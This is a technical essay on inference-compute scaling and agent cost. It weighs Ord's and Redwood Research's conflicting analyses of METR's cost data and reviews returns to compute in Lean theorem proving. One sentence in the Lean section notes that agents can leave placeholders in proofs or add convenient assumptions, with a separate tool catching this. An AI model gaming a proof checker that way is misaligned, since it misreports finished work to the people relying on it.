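The trade-off between training and inference compute matters for proposals to regulate AI by limiting training compute. Ord has argued that developers could weaken such limits by using more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla considers the extreme case in which a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27. If making up for each factor of 10 in training compute takes 10^1.4 times as much inference compute, the model would need about 16,000 times as much in total. With a factor of 10^1.16 instead, it would need about 3,000 times as much.

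Ruiloba Portilla doubts that the exchange extends so far, because in every period studied, scores levelled off as inference tokens increased. The token count at which scores peaked generally rose over time, but the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend. Most of these benchmarks consist of short questions, so their plateaus are weak evidence about agents that can test their work over hours, as they can on AISI's cyber tasks.

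## Cost records from METR's runs: two opposing readings

METR also recorded how much agents spent in its runs, so its data can be used to study how the time horizon grows with cost on software tasks. Ord and Redwood Research both used these records to ask whether AI agents are getting more expensive relative to the people whose work they do, and they reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement is about whether the cost of a two-hour horizon should be the most that any run was allowed to spend or what the agent actually spent on a two-hour task.

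### How METR made the charts

In 2025, METR charted time horizon against dollars spent in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, and against tokens used in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. As METR explained in the Codex-Max report in November, it gave each model one fixed budget rather than running separate experiments at different budgets. It calculated the results for every lower budget by counting runs still unfinished at that budget as failures.

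AISI later used the same method on its cyber tasks. The method needs only one set of runs to produce a whole curve, but the result depends on when agents submit. An agent that has working code after $1 and spends another $2 checking it gets no credit until $3.

Some agents submit only at the last moment. METR reminds a model to submit when it is about to run out of tokens, and several curves jump at that point after a long flat stretch. Ord takes the jumps to mean that these models were still making progress while their curves looked flat, but they may instead have finished much earlier and not submitted.

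METR drew the charts to check that its budgets were large enough, not to measure returns. It gave Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget yet, partly because the model's programming interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. The model generally made good use of the tokens, but the benefit was "modest beyond 5M tokens". An elasticity of 0.3 between 5 million and 32 million tokens would have lengthened the horizon by about 75%, so the actual elasticity in that range was probably lower. METR also warned against comparing token use between models, since their interfaces and scaffolds differed.

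### Rising hourly costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examines how the "hourly" cost of agents is changing. The hourly cost is the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. If horizons triple every year and the cost of reaching them also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizons, part of METR's trend comes from heavier spending, and models will be too expensive for practical use when they first reach a given horizon.

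There was reason to suspect this. By Ord's figures, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size over seven years, and the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold, although large efficiency gains had offset some of the cost. METR's total spending on each model could not confirm or refute the suspicion, because METR sometimes stopped soon after a model's performance levelled off and sometimes spent many times more than it needed to.

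Ord therefore turned to the GPT-5 chart. On its logarithmic axes, each constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. Sliding such a line until it touches a model's curve gives the lowest hourly cost the model achieves, and Ord calls the point of contact the sweet spot. The elasticity there is 1, so an extra dollar adds as much to the horizon as the average dollar spent so far. The horizon grows faster than the cost below this level of spending and more slowly above it. Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, but on a smooth curve they set in slightly earlier.

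Ord marked the start of the plateau at the saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The table gives the main figures Ord read from the chart, plus a calculated cost per task where Ord gave a task length.

| Model and point on its curve | Cost per human hour | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
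| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4, start of final plateau | $13 | – |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $9.75 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | – |
| o3, full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $240 for 2 hours |

GPT-5's two points imply an elasticity of

log(120 / 45) / log(240 / 9.75) = 0.31

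At that rate, doubling the horizon takes nearly ten times the money. The rate is close to the elasticity of 1/3 in Greenblatt's example of returns well below linear.

These figures are a serious reason not to extrapolate METR's trend. METR measures its headline horizons on the plateau, where a model is most expensive relative to a person. At two hours, GPT-5 appears to cost as much as an engineer and still fails half the time. For o3, the cost is nearly three times an engineer's pay. Models with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Sweet-spot costs differed by a factor of 100 between models, while horizons differed by a factor of about 15. If that pattern continued, practical use would fall further and further behind METR's reported horizons.

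Ord cautioned that the chart covered few models and that jumps at the ends of some curves made the plateaus hard to locate. Ord had also not fitted any trend lines. The token prices for OpenAI's newest models seemed to be estimated from the price of the older o1. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller on the Codex-Max chart, which counts tokens, so Ord suspected that the dollar costs were somewhat too high. Ord called the evidence for rising hourly costs moderate in the article, and "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in a later forum discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

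If each GPT-5 token cost a fifth of the estimate, the hourly costs would fall from $13 and $120 to $2.60 and $24, but the elasticity would still be 0.31, because both costs shrink by the same factor. The comparison between models is more sensitive to pricing errors, since it relies heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the two models with estimated prices.

Even if Ord's hourly costs were right, they might fall. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, pointed out that every model Ord considered was state of the art when it came out. The price of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly afterwards, partly because developers can train smaller models to match older, larger ones. Ord had allowed for some of this, writing that users would have to wait for prices to come down. The length of that wait depends on how fast prices fall compared with how fast hourly costs rise at the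 frontier.

### A flat cost ratio

A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested an easy test of whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. A fuller analysis, published on the same blog in 2026 and inspired by Greenblatt's ideas, used METR's public data on individual runs and reached a conclusion that conflicts with Ord's.

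For each model, the analysis calculated the median cost ratio of successful runs on tasks whose length was within roughly 25% of the model's 50% horizon. The median was about 3% for current frontier models and showed no upward trend across successive models, even as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Using a wider or narrower range of task lengths made little difference.

Even if the ratio of AI cost to human wages stays constant, the cost per task rises as tasks get longer. Ord and Redwood can therefore agree that the cost per task has grown exponentially, while disagreeing about whether it has grown faster than the wages a human would be paid for the same work.

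Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as task length rose. This is evidence against the objection that a few very expensive successes on long tasks are responsible for the longer horizons, because the ratio should then have risen. Redwood did not conclude that agents are more efficient at long tasks. Agents pass few long tasks, and the ones they pass are probably those that happen to be cheap.

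Redwood's most useful calculation puts a limit on the cost ratio. It defines an affordable horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing at an acceptable cost:

P(success and affordable) = P(success) × P(affordable, given success)

Redwood fitted a separate logistic curve to each factor because the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, while the chance that a success is affordable rises. The cost limits ranged from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost. At Ord's wage of $120 an hour, the lowest limit allows $3.75 per hour of human work. For models released after 2024, affordable horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, depending on the limit, and horizons with no cost limit grew at about the same pace. The equivalent 80% horizons doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

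The low ratio alone does not show how much an operator would gain by spending more. If the 3% is taken at face value and the operator is willing to pay as much as a person would cost, the horizon could grow nearly fivefold with an elasticity of 0.31 from that point on, but only by about half with an elasticity of 0.1. Redwood expects that extra spending might lengthen horizons, but regards any such gain as an addition to METR's trend rather than an explanation of it.

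### Why a budget cap can inflate the hourly cost

The two analyses start from similar records but reach very different costs. Redwood found a median cost of $1.29 for GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks, while Ord's figure for two-hour tasks was $240. Some of the difference comes from pricing GPT-5's tokens like o1's, but a large part comes from the method.

Each point on METR's chart pairs a horizon with a spending cap that applies to every task in the suite, however long. METR fits one curve to all the results, so a 50% horizon depends on results at every task length. A model with a two-hour horizon completes some eight-hour tasks, and those successes raise its measured horizon. They also cost more than successes on two-hour tasks, so a cap low enough to cut them off shortens the measured horizon even if it leaves every two-hour task unaffected.

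A hypothetical agent shows how large the effect can be. Suppose its 50% horizon is two hours, its β is 0.6, and every success costs exactly $1 per hour of human work. It tries nine tasks, each twice as long as the one before, from about four minutes to 16 hours. The table shows the effect of counting successes that cost more than the cap as failures and fitting a new logistic curve to the expected results.

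| Cap per task | Fitted 50% horizon | Cap divided by horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 47 minutes | $1.28 per hour |
| $2 | 1 hour 6 minutes | $1.81 per hour |
| $4 | 1 hour 26 minutes | $2.78 per hour |
| $8 | 1 hour 44 minutes | $4.60 per hour |
| $16 | 2 hours | $8.00 per hour |

Although an hour's work never costs more than $1, the hourly cost seems to rise steeply, to eight times the true figure. The agent completes only 14% of 16-hour tasks, but those successes don't count until the cap reaches $16. Dividing $16 by two hours then treats the cost of a 16-hour task as the cost of a two-hour task.

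The elasticity is misleading too. Between caps of $2 and $16 it is 0.28, almost the same as the 0.31 from Ord's figures for GPT-5. But an operator who allowed this agent $1 for each hour of human work would get the full two-hour horizon, and spending more would add nothing. The true curve has an elasticity of 1 up to two hours and zero after that, and the uniform cap spreads that drop over a wide range of spending. GPT-5's curve could therefore have a similar slope even if its returns were linear until they stopped.

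The costs of real runs vary even among tasks of the same length, which adds a further distortion. The cap must be high enough to cover the most expensive runs that help raise the horizon, but a typical run costs far less.

Redwood's breakdown of GPT-5's curve fits this account. As the cap rose, GPT-5's horizon grew from about 30 seconds to about 3.5 hours. The 3.5-hour figure is higher than the one on Ord's chart because METR had since updated its estimates. Below $1, most of the growth came from tasks of up to 16 minutes. Above $10, the horizon rose from about two hours towards 3.5, mainly because GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of 4 to 16 hours.

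For several models, Redwood divided the cap at which the model reached 95% of its full horizon by the horizon. This gave hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs on tasks near the horizon. Because the error varied so much between models, Redwood argued that the method could not reliably show even the direction of the trend. Ord used the saturation point rather than the 95% cap, so these factors cannot be used directly to correct Ord's figures. Redwood thought the same problem also affected the sweet spots, though perhaps less.

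A cap is realistic if an operator must set the same limit for every job without knowing how long each will take. Even then, the operator pays only for what the runs use, and many stop well short of the limit. METR later noted that the relationship between spending and performance depends on whether every task gets the same fixed budget or an average budget is spread according to difficulty. Ord's figures apply to the fixed budget, while a company that can roughly judge the size of a job would come closer to Redwood's figures.

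### How far the reply holds up

Redwood's 3% comes from a sample that, like AISI's plot of the cheapest successes, leaves out tasks that cost too much to finish. If an agent needed $5 for half of all two-hour tasks and $500 for the other half, and every run stopped at $50, the successes would all cost $5, or about 2% of an engineer's pay for two hours.

Redwood acknowledged this selection effect and ran two checks. Including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but made little difference for most other models. At the 80% horizon, where most runs succeed and selection is weaker, the ratio was still below 1 and did not trend upward, although o1-preview and o1 were notably more expensive. Selection is therefore unlikely to hide a steep rise, but the absolute level of 3% remains uncertain.

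The 3% also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success and failures cost as much as successes, each success would cost about 6% of human pay. That is still cheap, but the cost would be higher if the operator also kept retrying tasks that the model always fails.

The token prices are approximate. METR's data give only the total number of tokens for most runs, so Redwood multiplied it by the simple average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. This assumes that agents read and write equal numbers of tokens. An agent that rereads its context at every step reads far more than it writes, and reading is cheaper. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, an even split averages $9 per million, whereas nine input tokens for every output token averages $4.20. The true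 costs could therefore be lower than Redwood's estimates, although Redwood compared its estimates with the exact costs of a few tasks and found them reasonable.

Errors that differ between models matter more for the trend. For example, OpenRouter listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price, and overstating an older model's cost makes a later rise harder to see. Redwood also had to use newer versions' prices for o1-preview and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A twofold error for one model could hide a small increase in the cost ratio, but not a hundredfold one.

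METR's scaffolds also differ between models, and Redwood found no data that held them constant. Scaffolds can have a large effect on horizons. METR estimated a 50% horizon of less than an hour for Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold, though on a somewhat different set of tasks. Redwood argued that scaffolds would have to change costs many times over to alter the trend. That may well be right across horizons from minutes to hours, but not for a comparison of two neighbouring models.

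The affordable horizons are the strongest part of the reply, because they count expensive successes as failures instead of leaving them out. They probably understate what models can do on a budget, since METR asked its agents to complete the tasks, not to save money, and a model told it had a tight budget could probably do some of them more cheaply. The main weakness is the small number of models, some of which the strictest limits exclude. The affordability curve also rests on very few runs at the longest tasks.

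Redwood's evidence on the trend is better than Ord's because it covers more and newer models and compares the cost of each run with the pay for the same task. This evidence makes it unlikely that rising cost ratios produced most of the growth in METR's horizons during the period it covers. It does not show that any one model has near-linear returns, because the flat trend runs across different models, each measured at its own horizon.

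Both analyses also value tasks by human wages, so a task's value doubles when the time a person needs for it doubles. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* doubted this. If being able to do longer tasks is worth more than the wages for those hours, AI could still be worth its cost even as the cost ratio rises.

### Slopes of five or more at low spending

Ord and Greenblatt also discussed the start of the curves, where Greenblatt had expected an agent's horizon to grow about linearly with spending. Ord replied that METR's data looked better than linear there. Ord estimated by eye that some early slopes were 5 or higher, which would mean that doubling the spending lengthens the horizon at least 32-fold. Ord thought this was even more reason to treat the early part of the curve separately from the later part.

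Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when an agent working to a large budget is cut off early, not the best an agent could achieve at each budget. GPT-5 sometimes left part of a task until its budget had nearly run out, so its results at low spending looked much worse than they needed to. Greenblatt expected slopes closer to 1 for agents set up to do well on small budgets. Ord accepted that the curves were not the best achievable.

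A fixed starting cost would be enough to produce such slopes. Suppose an agent spends an amount F reading the instructions and exploring its files before it does anything useful, and then r for each hour of human work. A budget of C allows it to finish tasks of length

h = (C − F) / r

and the elasticity is C / (C − F). That is 5 when the budget is a quarter above the starting cost, 2 when it is double, and 1.1 when it is eleven times as large. The work itself has linear returns throughout. An agent that routinely checks its answer before submitting adds to F in the same way. If F is similar for most tasks, very steep slopes will appear only at very low spending, where they have little practical importance.

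Ord also observed that the curves for o1, o3 and GPT-5 crossed, with o1 doing better than the newer models at small token budgets. This is harder to explain by cutting runs short. Perhaps more training on long reasoning makes a model slower to commit to an answer. The newer models might also have done better if told to hurry, so the crossing does not prove that they are less efficient on short tasks.

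### Could the flat stretch of difficulty explain them?

The steep part of GPT-5's curve lies partly in a range where task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks in October 2026. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability and f is a smooth curve, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty. The slope β is also the same for every model, which METR's follow-up research had found to predict better than a separate slope for each. A more elaborate version also gave each task its own difficulty and allowed for similarities between tasks from the same family.

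To test the curves, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, within the range from 2 to 30 minutes where f is nearly flat. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

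That suggests a possible cause of the steep slopes, although Nguyen and Fithian had no cost data and did not propose it. A small gain in ability would move a model's horizon across the whole stretch. In their version, the horizon satisfies f(log₂ h) = α/β, so the elasticity is the straight-line elasticity divided by the slope of f. If f rose at only a fifth of its usual rate between 2 and 30 minutes, an elasticity of 1 would become 5, and the horizon could grow 15-fold across that range for about 1.7 times the money.

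But METR's charts use the straight line, which has no flat stretch. After rescaling their own ability scores, Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published horizons followed those scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they followed the re-estimated horizons. In effect, METR's method seems to plot ability in units of time. A model that improves steadily with spending should therefore produce a fairly steady line on METR's chart. The steep slopes would appear only if the chart used the curve instead.

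So the flat stretch is probably not the main reason for the slopes that Ord saw. This is uncertain because the close match comes from comparing different models at generous budgets, whereas each curve on the cost charts follows a single model whose runs were cut off. At low spending, a run may fail because it reached its spending limit rather than because the task is too hard. Two tasks can be equally difficult for an agent but take very different numbers of tokens.

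### Measuring at budgets the agent knows about

The obvious way to settle the question is to run the same agent with several different budgets, telling it each budget in advance. In July 2026, METR recommended that evaluators ideally tell both people and agents how much they can spend and how their work will be scored. It also wanted costs to include everything the work requires, such as computing time for experiments, which token counts leave out.

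Redwood reports that METR has found a larger token budget can lengthen a model's 50% horizon, though the gain was fairly limited when the model worked in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. AISI's elasticities of 0.60 and 0.65 on cyber tasks come from cutting runs short and from using a single cap for all tasks, so they have the same two distortions as METR's charts. Cutting runs short makes the slope too steep because the agents were working as if they had a larger budget, while a uniform cap can make it too shallow near the plateau. Without separate runs, there is no good way to tell which distortion is larger.

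METR has also started to compare what people and agents achieve for a given cost. METR (2026) did this for the task of speeding up the training of a small language model, and looked for the budget above which people become the better value. The study gives a full curve of human results against cost, whereas the time-horizon charts assume a straight line. But it covers only one optimisation problem, with a continuous score, so it does not show how the 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would change with the budget.

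## Formal proofs in Lean: evidence from repeated attempts and large projects

Lean's checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, whereas the tests for METR's software tasks can miss errors. An operator can therefore keep paying for attempts at a Lean proof until the checker accepts one. Greenblatt nevertheless gives Lean proofs as an example of a domain where agents may be at an exponential disadvantage to people. If they are, reliable checking is not enough to ensure good returns to inference compute.

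### What Lean checks

In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof is code that has that type. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) compares a proof that ρ < 1, which has the type "ρ < 1", to a number ρ, which has the type "real number". A small program called the kernel checks that the code has the type it claims. People and AI models usually build the code with commands called tactics, which turn the current goal into simpler ones until none remain. They also use Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

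The kernel could contain a bug, so programmers have written several independent ones. According to slides from Lean's developers, a disagreement between kernels exposes errors that a single kernel would miss. A greater risk is that the Lean statement does not mean what its author intended. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, ran agents on a public collection of formalised conjectures and obtained a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, because the Lean version left out a hypothesis. Agents can also leave a placeholder in a proof or add a convenient assumption, so a separate tool compares the finished file with the original statement.

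With these precautions, a wrong proof wastes only the compute spent on it. But Lean rejects a proof with one small gap just as it rejects one built on a hopeless idea. Its error messages and list of open goals show where a proof fails, but not whether the plan is good.

Provers therefore need a second guide, which can be wrong. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a neural network to estimate how many steps a partial proof still needs. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) splits a theorem into lemmas and uses a language model to assess the split, because Lean cannot check whether the hardest lemma is easier than the theorem.

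### What each doubling of compute buys

The simplest way to use more compute is to have a model write whole proofs until Lean accepts one. The first *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) did this on miniF2F, whose test set has 244 problems, mostly from school competitions. It solved 30.0% with one attempt per problem, 46.3% with 128 attempts and 50.0% with 65,536. Beyond 128 attempts, each doubling added only about 0.4 percentage points on average.

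*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reached much higher scores, but its curve had a similar shape. The largest model gained 4.1 points per doubling of attempts up to 32, then 0.8 points per doubling up to 8,192. Reasoning for longer was a far better use of tokens than making more attempts. The model solved 82.4% of the problems in 32 attempts with reasoning, compared with 78.3% in 8,192 attempts without it, which used about 29 times as many tokens. The reasoning mode had also received extra training, so compute does not explain the whole difference.

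The results for AlphaProof cover the widest range of compute, from 2 minutes to 500 days per problem on one of Google's TPU chips (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). With up to 12 TPU-hours per problem, AlphaProof searched a tree of partial proofs, using a neural network to choose which branch to extend. With more compute, it generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, learned from the ones it could prove or disprove, and then returned to the original.

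Tree search gained about 1.3 points per doubling of compute on two sets of competition problems, and training at test time gained about 1.6. Switching to training at test time kept the solve rate rising through another thousandfold increase in compute. The gains varied by subject. Over the full range of compute, Hubert and colleagues found that the solve rate on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) rose from 39% to 76% in number theory but only from 11% to 20% in combinatorics.

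The table compares these results with those of newer provers. The units of compute differ, but a doubling means the same thing in each. PutnamBench contains problems from an American undergraduate competition, and ProofNet contains textbook theorems. FC100 is a sample of 100 research conjectures with known solutions.

| Prover | Benchmark | Compute per problem | Solved | Points per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
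| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | miniF2F | 32 to 8,192 attempts | 82.4% to 88.9% | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | PutnamBench | 32 to 1,024 attempts | 3.3% to 7.4% | 0.8 |
| AlphaProof | PutnamBench (held-out part) | 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days | 27.9% to 56.1% | 1.5 |
| AlphaProof | Past IMO problems | 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days | 33.2% to 58.3% | 1.4 |
| OProver-32B | PutnamBench | 8 to 256 proofs | 6.4% to 11.3% | 1.0 |
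| OProver-32B | ProofNet | 8 to 256 proofs | 25.6% to 32.8% | 1.4 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | FC100 | about $0.30 to $4.89 | 50% to 64% | 3.5 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | FC100 | $25 to $150 | 66% to 73% | 2.7 |

*OProver* (2026) reports that gains shrank with each doubling on all five of its benchmarks. On ProofNet, the first doubling added 2.1 points and the last added 0.9. Gains were closest to steady on PutnamBench, where the model failed on most problems. ByteDance found that the number of PutnamBench problems *Seed-Prover 1.5* solved rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Most of its solutions came within a few hours, but it kept finding new ones until the 53rd hour.

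h1, a simple loop that keeps a general-purpose model working on a proof, has the largest gains in the table. Its models are newer, and the conjectures in FC100 are a different kind of problem, so the higher rate does not necessarily come from the loop.

Better models have moved these curves much further than extra compute has. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that solved 86.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is 167 times larger, needed about 1,024 attempts to reach that level. AlphaProof solved 56% of its Putnam problems, using 500 TPU-days on each. By contrast, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports proofs of all 672 PutnamBench problems at an average of $4.72, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Some of that progress may reflect solutions in the training data,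 since the older competition problems have been public for decades.

### The price of the last problems

The average cost per problem understates the cost of the hardest ones. *Beyond the Library* (2026) lists two results for Aleph Prover, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With a cap of $400 per problem, it solved 637 of the 672 Putnam problems at an average of $54. With a cap of $1,400, it solved 668 at an average of $68.

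The average cost per solution rose much less than the cost of each additional solution. Aleph's first 637 solutions cost about $57 each, including failures, and the next 31 cost about $300 each. Moalla and colleagues put the average at about $74 by the time Aleph had solved all 672 problems. If the two sources count costs in the same way, the last four solutions cost roughly $1,000 each.

This increase is steep, but it does not show how the compute needed grows with task length. The last problems may take a person longer, or they may be ones that AI is bad at. Some of the compute is also avoidable. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) found that giving an agent a fixed number of steps wastes a great deal of compute, and that the main saving comes from cutting unnecessary attempts.

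### Reading errors and splitting theorems

A prover that reads Lean's error messages can repair a proof instead of starting again. The original *Seed-Prover* (2025) solved one IMO problem this way with a budget equivalent to 64–256 whole proofs. Without repair, the same problem took 8,192 samples, or 32 to 128 times as many.

*OProver* provides a broader test than a single problem. It held the total number of proofs fixed and varied how many went into repairing each attempt. On four benchmarks, more repair was better up to the maximum of 16 rounds, except at the smallest budgets. On PutnamBench, eight rounds did best, solving 11.3% of problems against 10.7% for 16 rounds. When most attempts are unlikely to succeed, starting a new one can help more than another round of repair.

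*OProver* also reports that removing error messages cut its PutnamBench score from 11.3% to 7.0%. This drop overstates the value of the error messages, because the version without them wrote only one proof per attempt and so used less compute.

How the agent works on its proof matters even more. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AxProverBase, which rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback. In h1, the model edits one file in small steps and sees the errors after each edit. With the same Gemini model and a $20 cap, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems and AxProverBase solved 18. Much of the gap came from practical details. For example, 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import, which could not happen in h1.

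Keeping a longer record of earlier work helped h1 only up to a point. On the same 100 problems, it solved 50 when it summarised its work and cleared its context after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it waited 200 turns.

Some systems split the theorem into lemmas and work on each one separately. *Seed-Prover 1.5* first writes a proof in ordinary language, then turns it into a Lean outline with the lemmas left unproved. A prover works on each lemma, and the system stores the ones it completes. If the prover can't prove a lemma, the system splits it again, and if a lemma turns out to be false, the system revises the outline. The prover alone solved 359 of 660 Putnam problems, and the full system solved 580. The full system also used more compute, and the number of problems it solved still rose only with the logarithm of compute.

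A fixed procedure for splitting theorems now seems to add little for strong models. Goedel-Architect, which assigns separate agents to the lemmas in a plan, solved 597 Putnam problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash at $1.47 each. With the same model, h1 solved 598 at $1.08 each. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* gives mixed results. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at low effort, its structured agent solved all 100 problems in a comparison for $350, while the unaided model solved 96 for $157. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the structured agent did better than the unaided model and cost slightly less.

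These comparisons are between a split into lemmas that the software imposes and one that the model chooses. A model in h1 can write its own lemmas, and it keeps whatever it has proved in the file, so the comparisons do not show that lemmas are useless.

Continuing a single attempt helps modestly on open problems. On five unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a single h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. Groups of three shorter attempts cost $202 to reach the same success rate. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than one long attempt. Long attempts should have had a much larger advantage if saved progress had made the cost of these proofs nearly linear.

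### lf-lean: decomposition with a known plan

Decomposition works much better when someone already knows the right pieces. In February 2026, Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presented a translation of all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq, another proof language, into Lean. For each statement, agents had to write a Lean version and prove it equivalent to the original. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and the average statement has 6.4 dependencies.

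When a model tried to translate a statement together with its dependencies, each additional dependency reduced the number of successes by a factor of about three. No run succeeded on a statement with more than nine dependencies. If the same reduction applied to every added dependency, a statement with the average number of dependencies would take about 1,100 times as many runs as one with none.

Theorem Labs then gave the agents dependencies that had already been translated and verified, so only the new statement remained. The agents completed 97% of the statements without help. Because each dependency now needed solving only once, total work should grow roughly in proportion to the number of statements. This is the clearest case in formal proof of checkpoints preventing exponential losses.

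The losses reappeared within individual statements. Theorem Labs rated a statement's difficulty mainly by how much compute it took, and longer statements were rated much harder. About 79% of statements with 8–13 new lines were rated easy, compared with 50% at 14–16 lines, 13% at 17–19 and none at 20 or more. Shorter pieces would presumably have helped, but the textbook did not contain them.

Theorem Labs estimated that the project would have taken people 2.75 years of work, including 2.5 years for the proofs. The proof estimate uses a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year from earlier projects. That rate gives about 2.3 years for the textbook's 6,000 lines of Rocq, but nearly ten years for the 25,000 lines of Lean.

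The 2.75-year estimate looks too high, even if the person who solved the hardest statements was unusually skilled or had help from AI. That person took about 15 hours to solve the six "extreme" statements that agents had failed on, which held up 33 others. This is an average of 2.5 hours each, whereas the estimate implies an average of more than four hours for every statement in the book. At 2.5 hours each, all 1,276 would take about 1.6 years, and most were far easier than those six.

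Whatever the true total, it is not a time horizon in METR's sense, because the equivalence proofs were almost independent and many people could have shared the work. Theorem Labs does not report the total tokens or dollars used. The agents wrote 7 million lines of Rocq proof to obtain about 215,000 lines after removing duplicates, or about 33 lines for every line kept. That ratio is a rough measure of how much search the agents needed, but it does not show how the amount grew with task length.

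Other verification projects show savings in human time rather than returns to compute. According to Lean's developers, the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to formalise and verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. The project took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies. Reasoning about function calls, one part that needed human insight, took two days.

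### Known proofs, open problems and the results of late 2026

Formalising a known proof and discovering a new one are different tasks, even though Lean checks both in the same way. A published proof already contains the main ideas and most of the lemmas. Formalising it means filling in steps that a mathematician would skip, but each is usually short and has a clear purpose. Someone looking for a new proof does not know which lemmas will help.

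In Moalla and colleagues' experiments, h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 of the 100 conjectures in FC100. All 100 had known solutions. It settled only eight of 236 targets listed as open. The agents did not receive the known solutions, but their models may have seen some in training, and open problems are probably harder anyway. One accepted attempt ran for 95 hours, so a lack of persistence alone does not explain the low success rate on open problems.

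Much larger efforts have since solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

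On 4 December, OpenAI followed with six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

Both results show that AI can now complete proofs far beyond those on the benchmarks. They do not show how time horizons grow with compute, because one success at one budget gives only one data point, even if its exact cost is known. Nobody knows how long a person would have taken, either. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, who reviewed the Yang-Mills proof, said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it rests on earlier human work that had not received proper credit.

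Moalla and colleagues report that in OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours. Without a token count, this total is hard to compare with the budgets of a few dollars that provers use on Putnam problems. It also doesn't separate time spent finding the argument from time spent checking it.

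### Are returns as poor as Greenblatt expected?

The success curves mostly fit Greenblatt's expectation of poor returns. If the slope relating success to task length (β) were 0.6, as it is on METR's software tasks, the gains in the table would imply elasticities of about 0.09 to 0.28. The highest of these elasticities is close to the rough figure of 0.24 for FrontierMath. Across this range, doubling the time horizon would take from 12 to more than 1,500 times as much compute.

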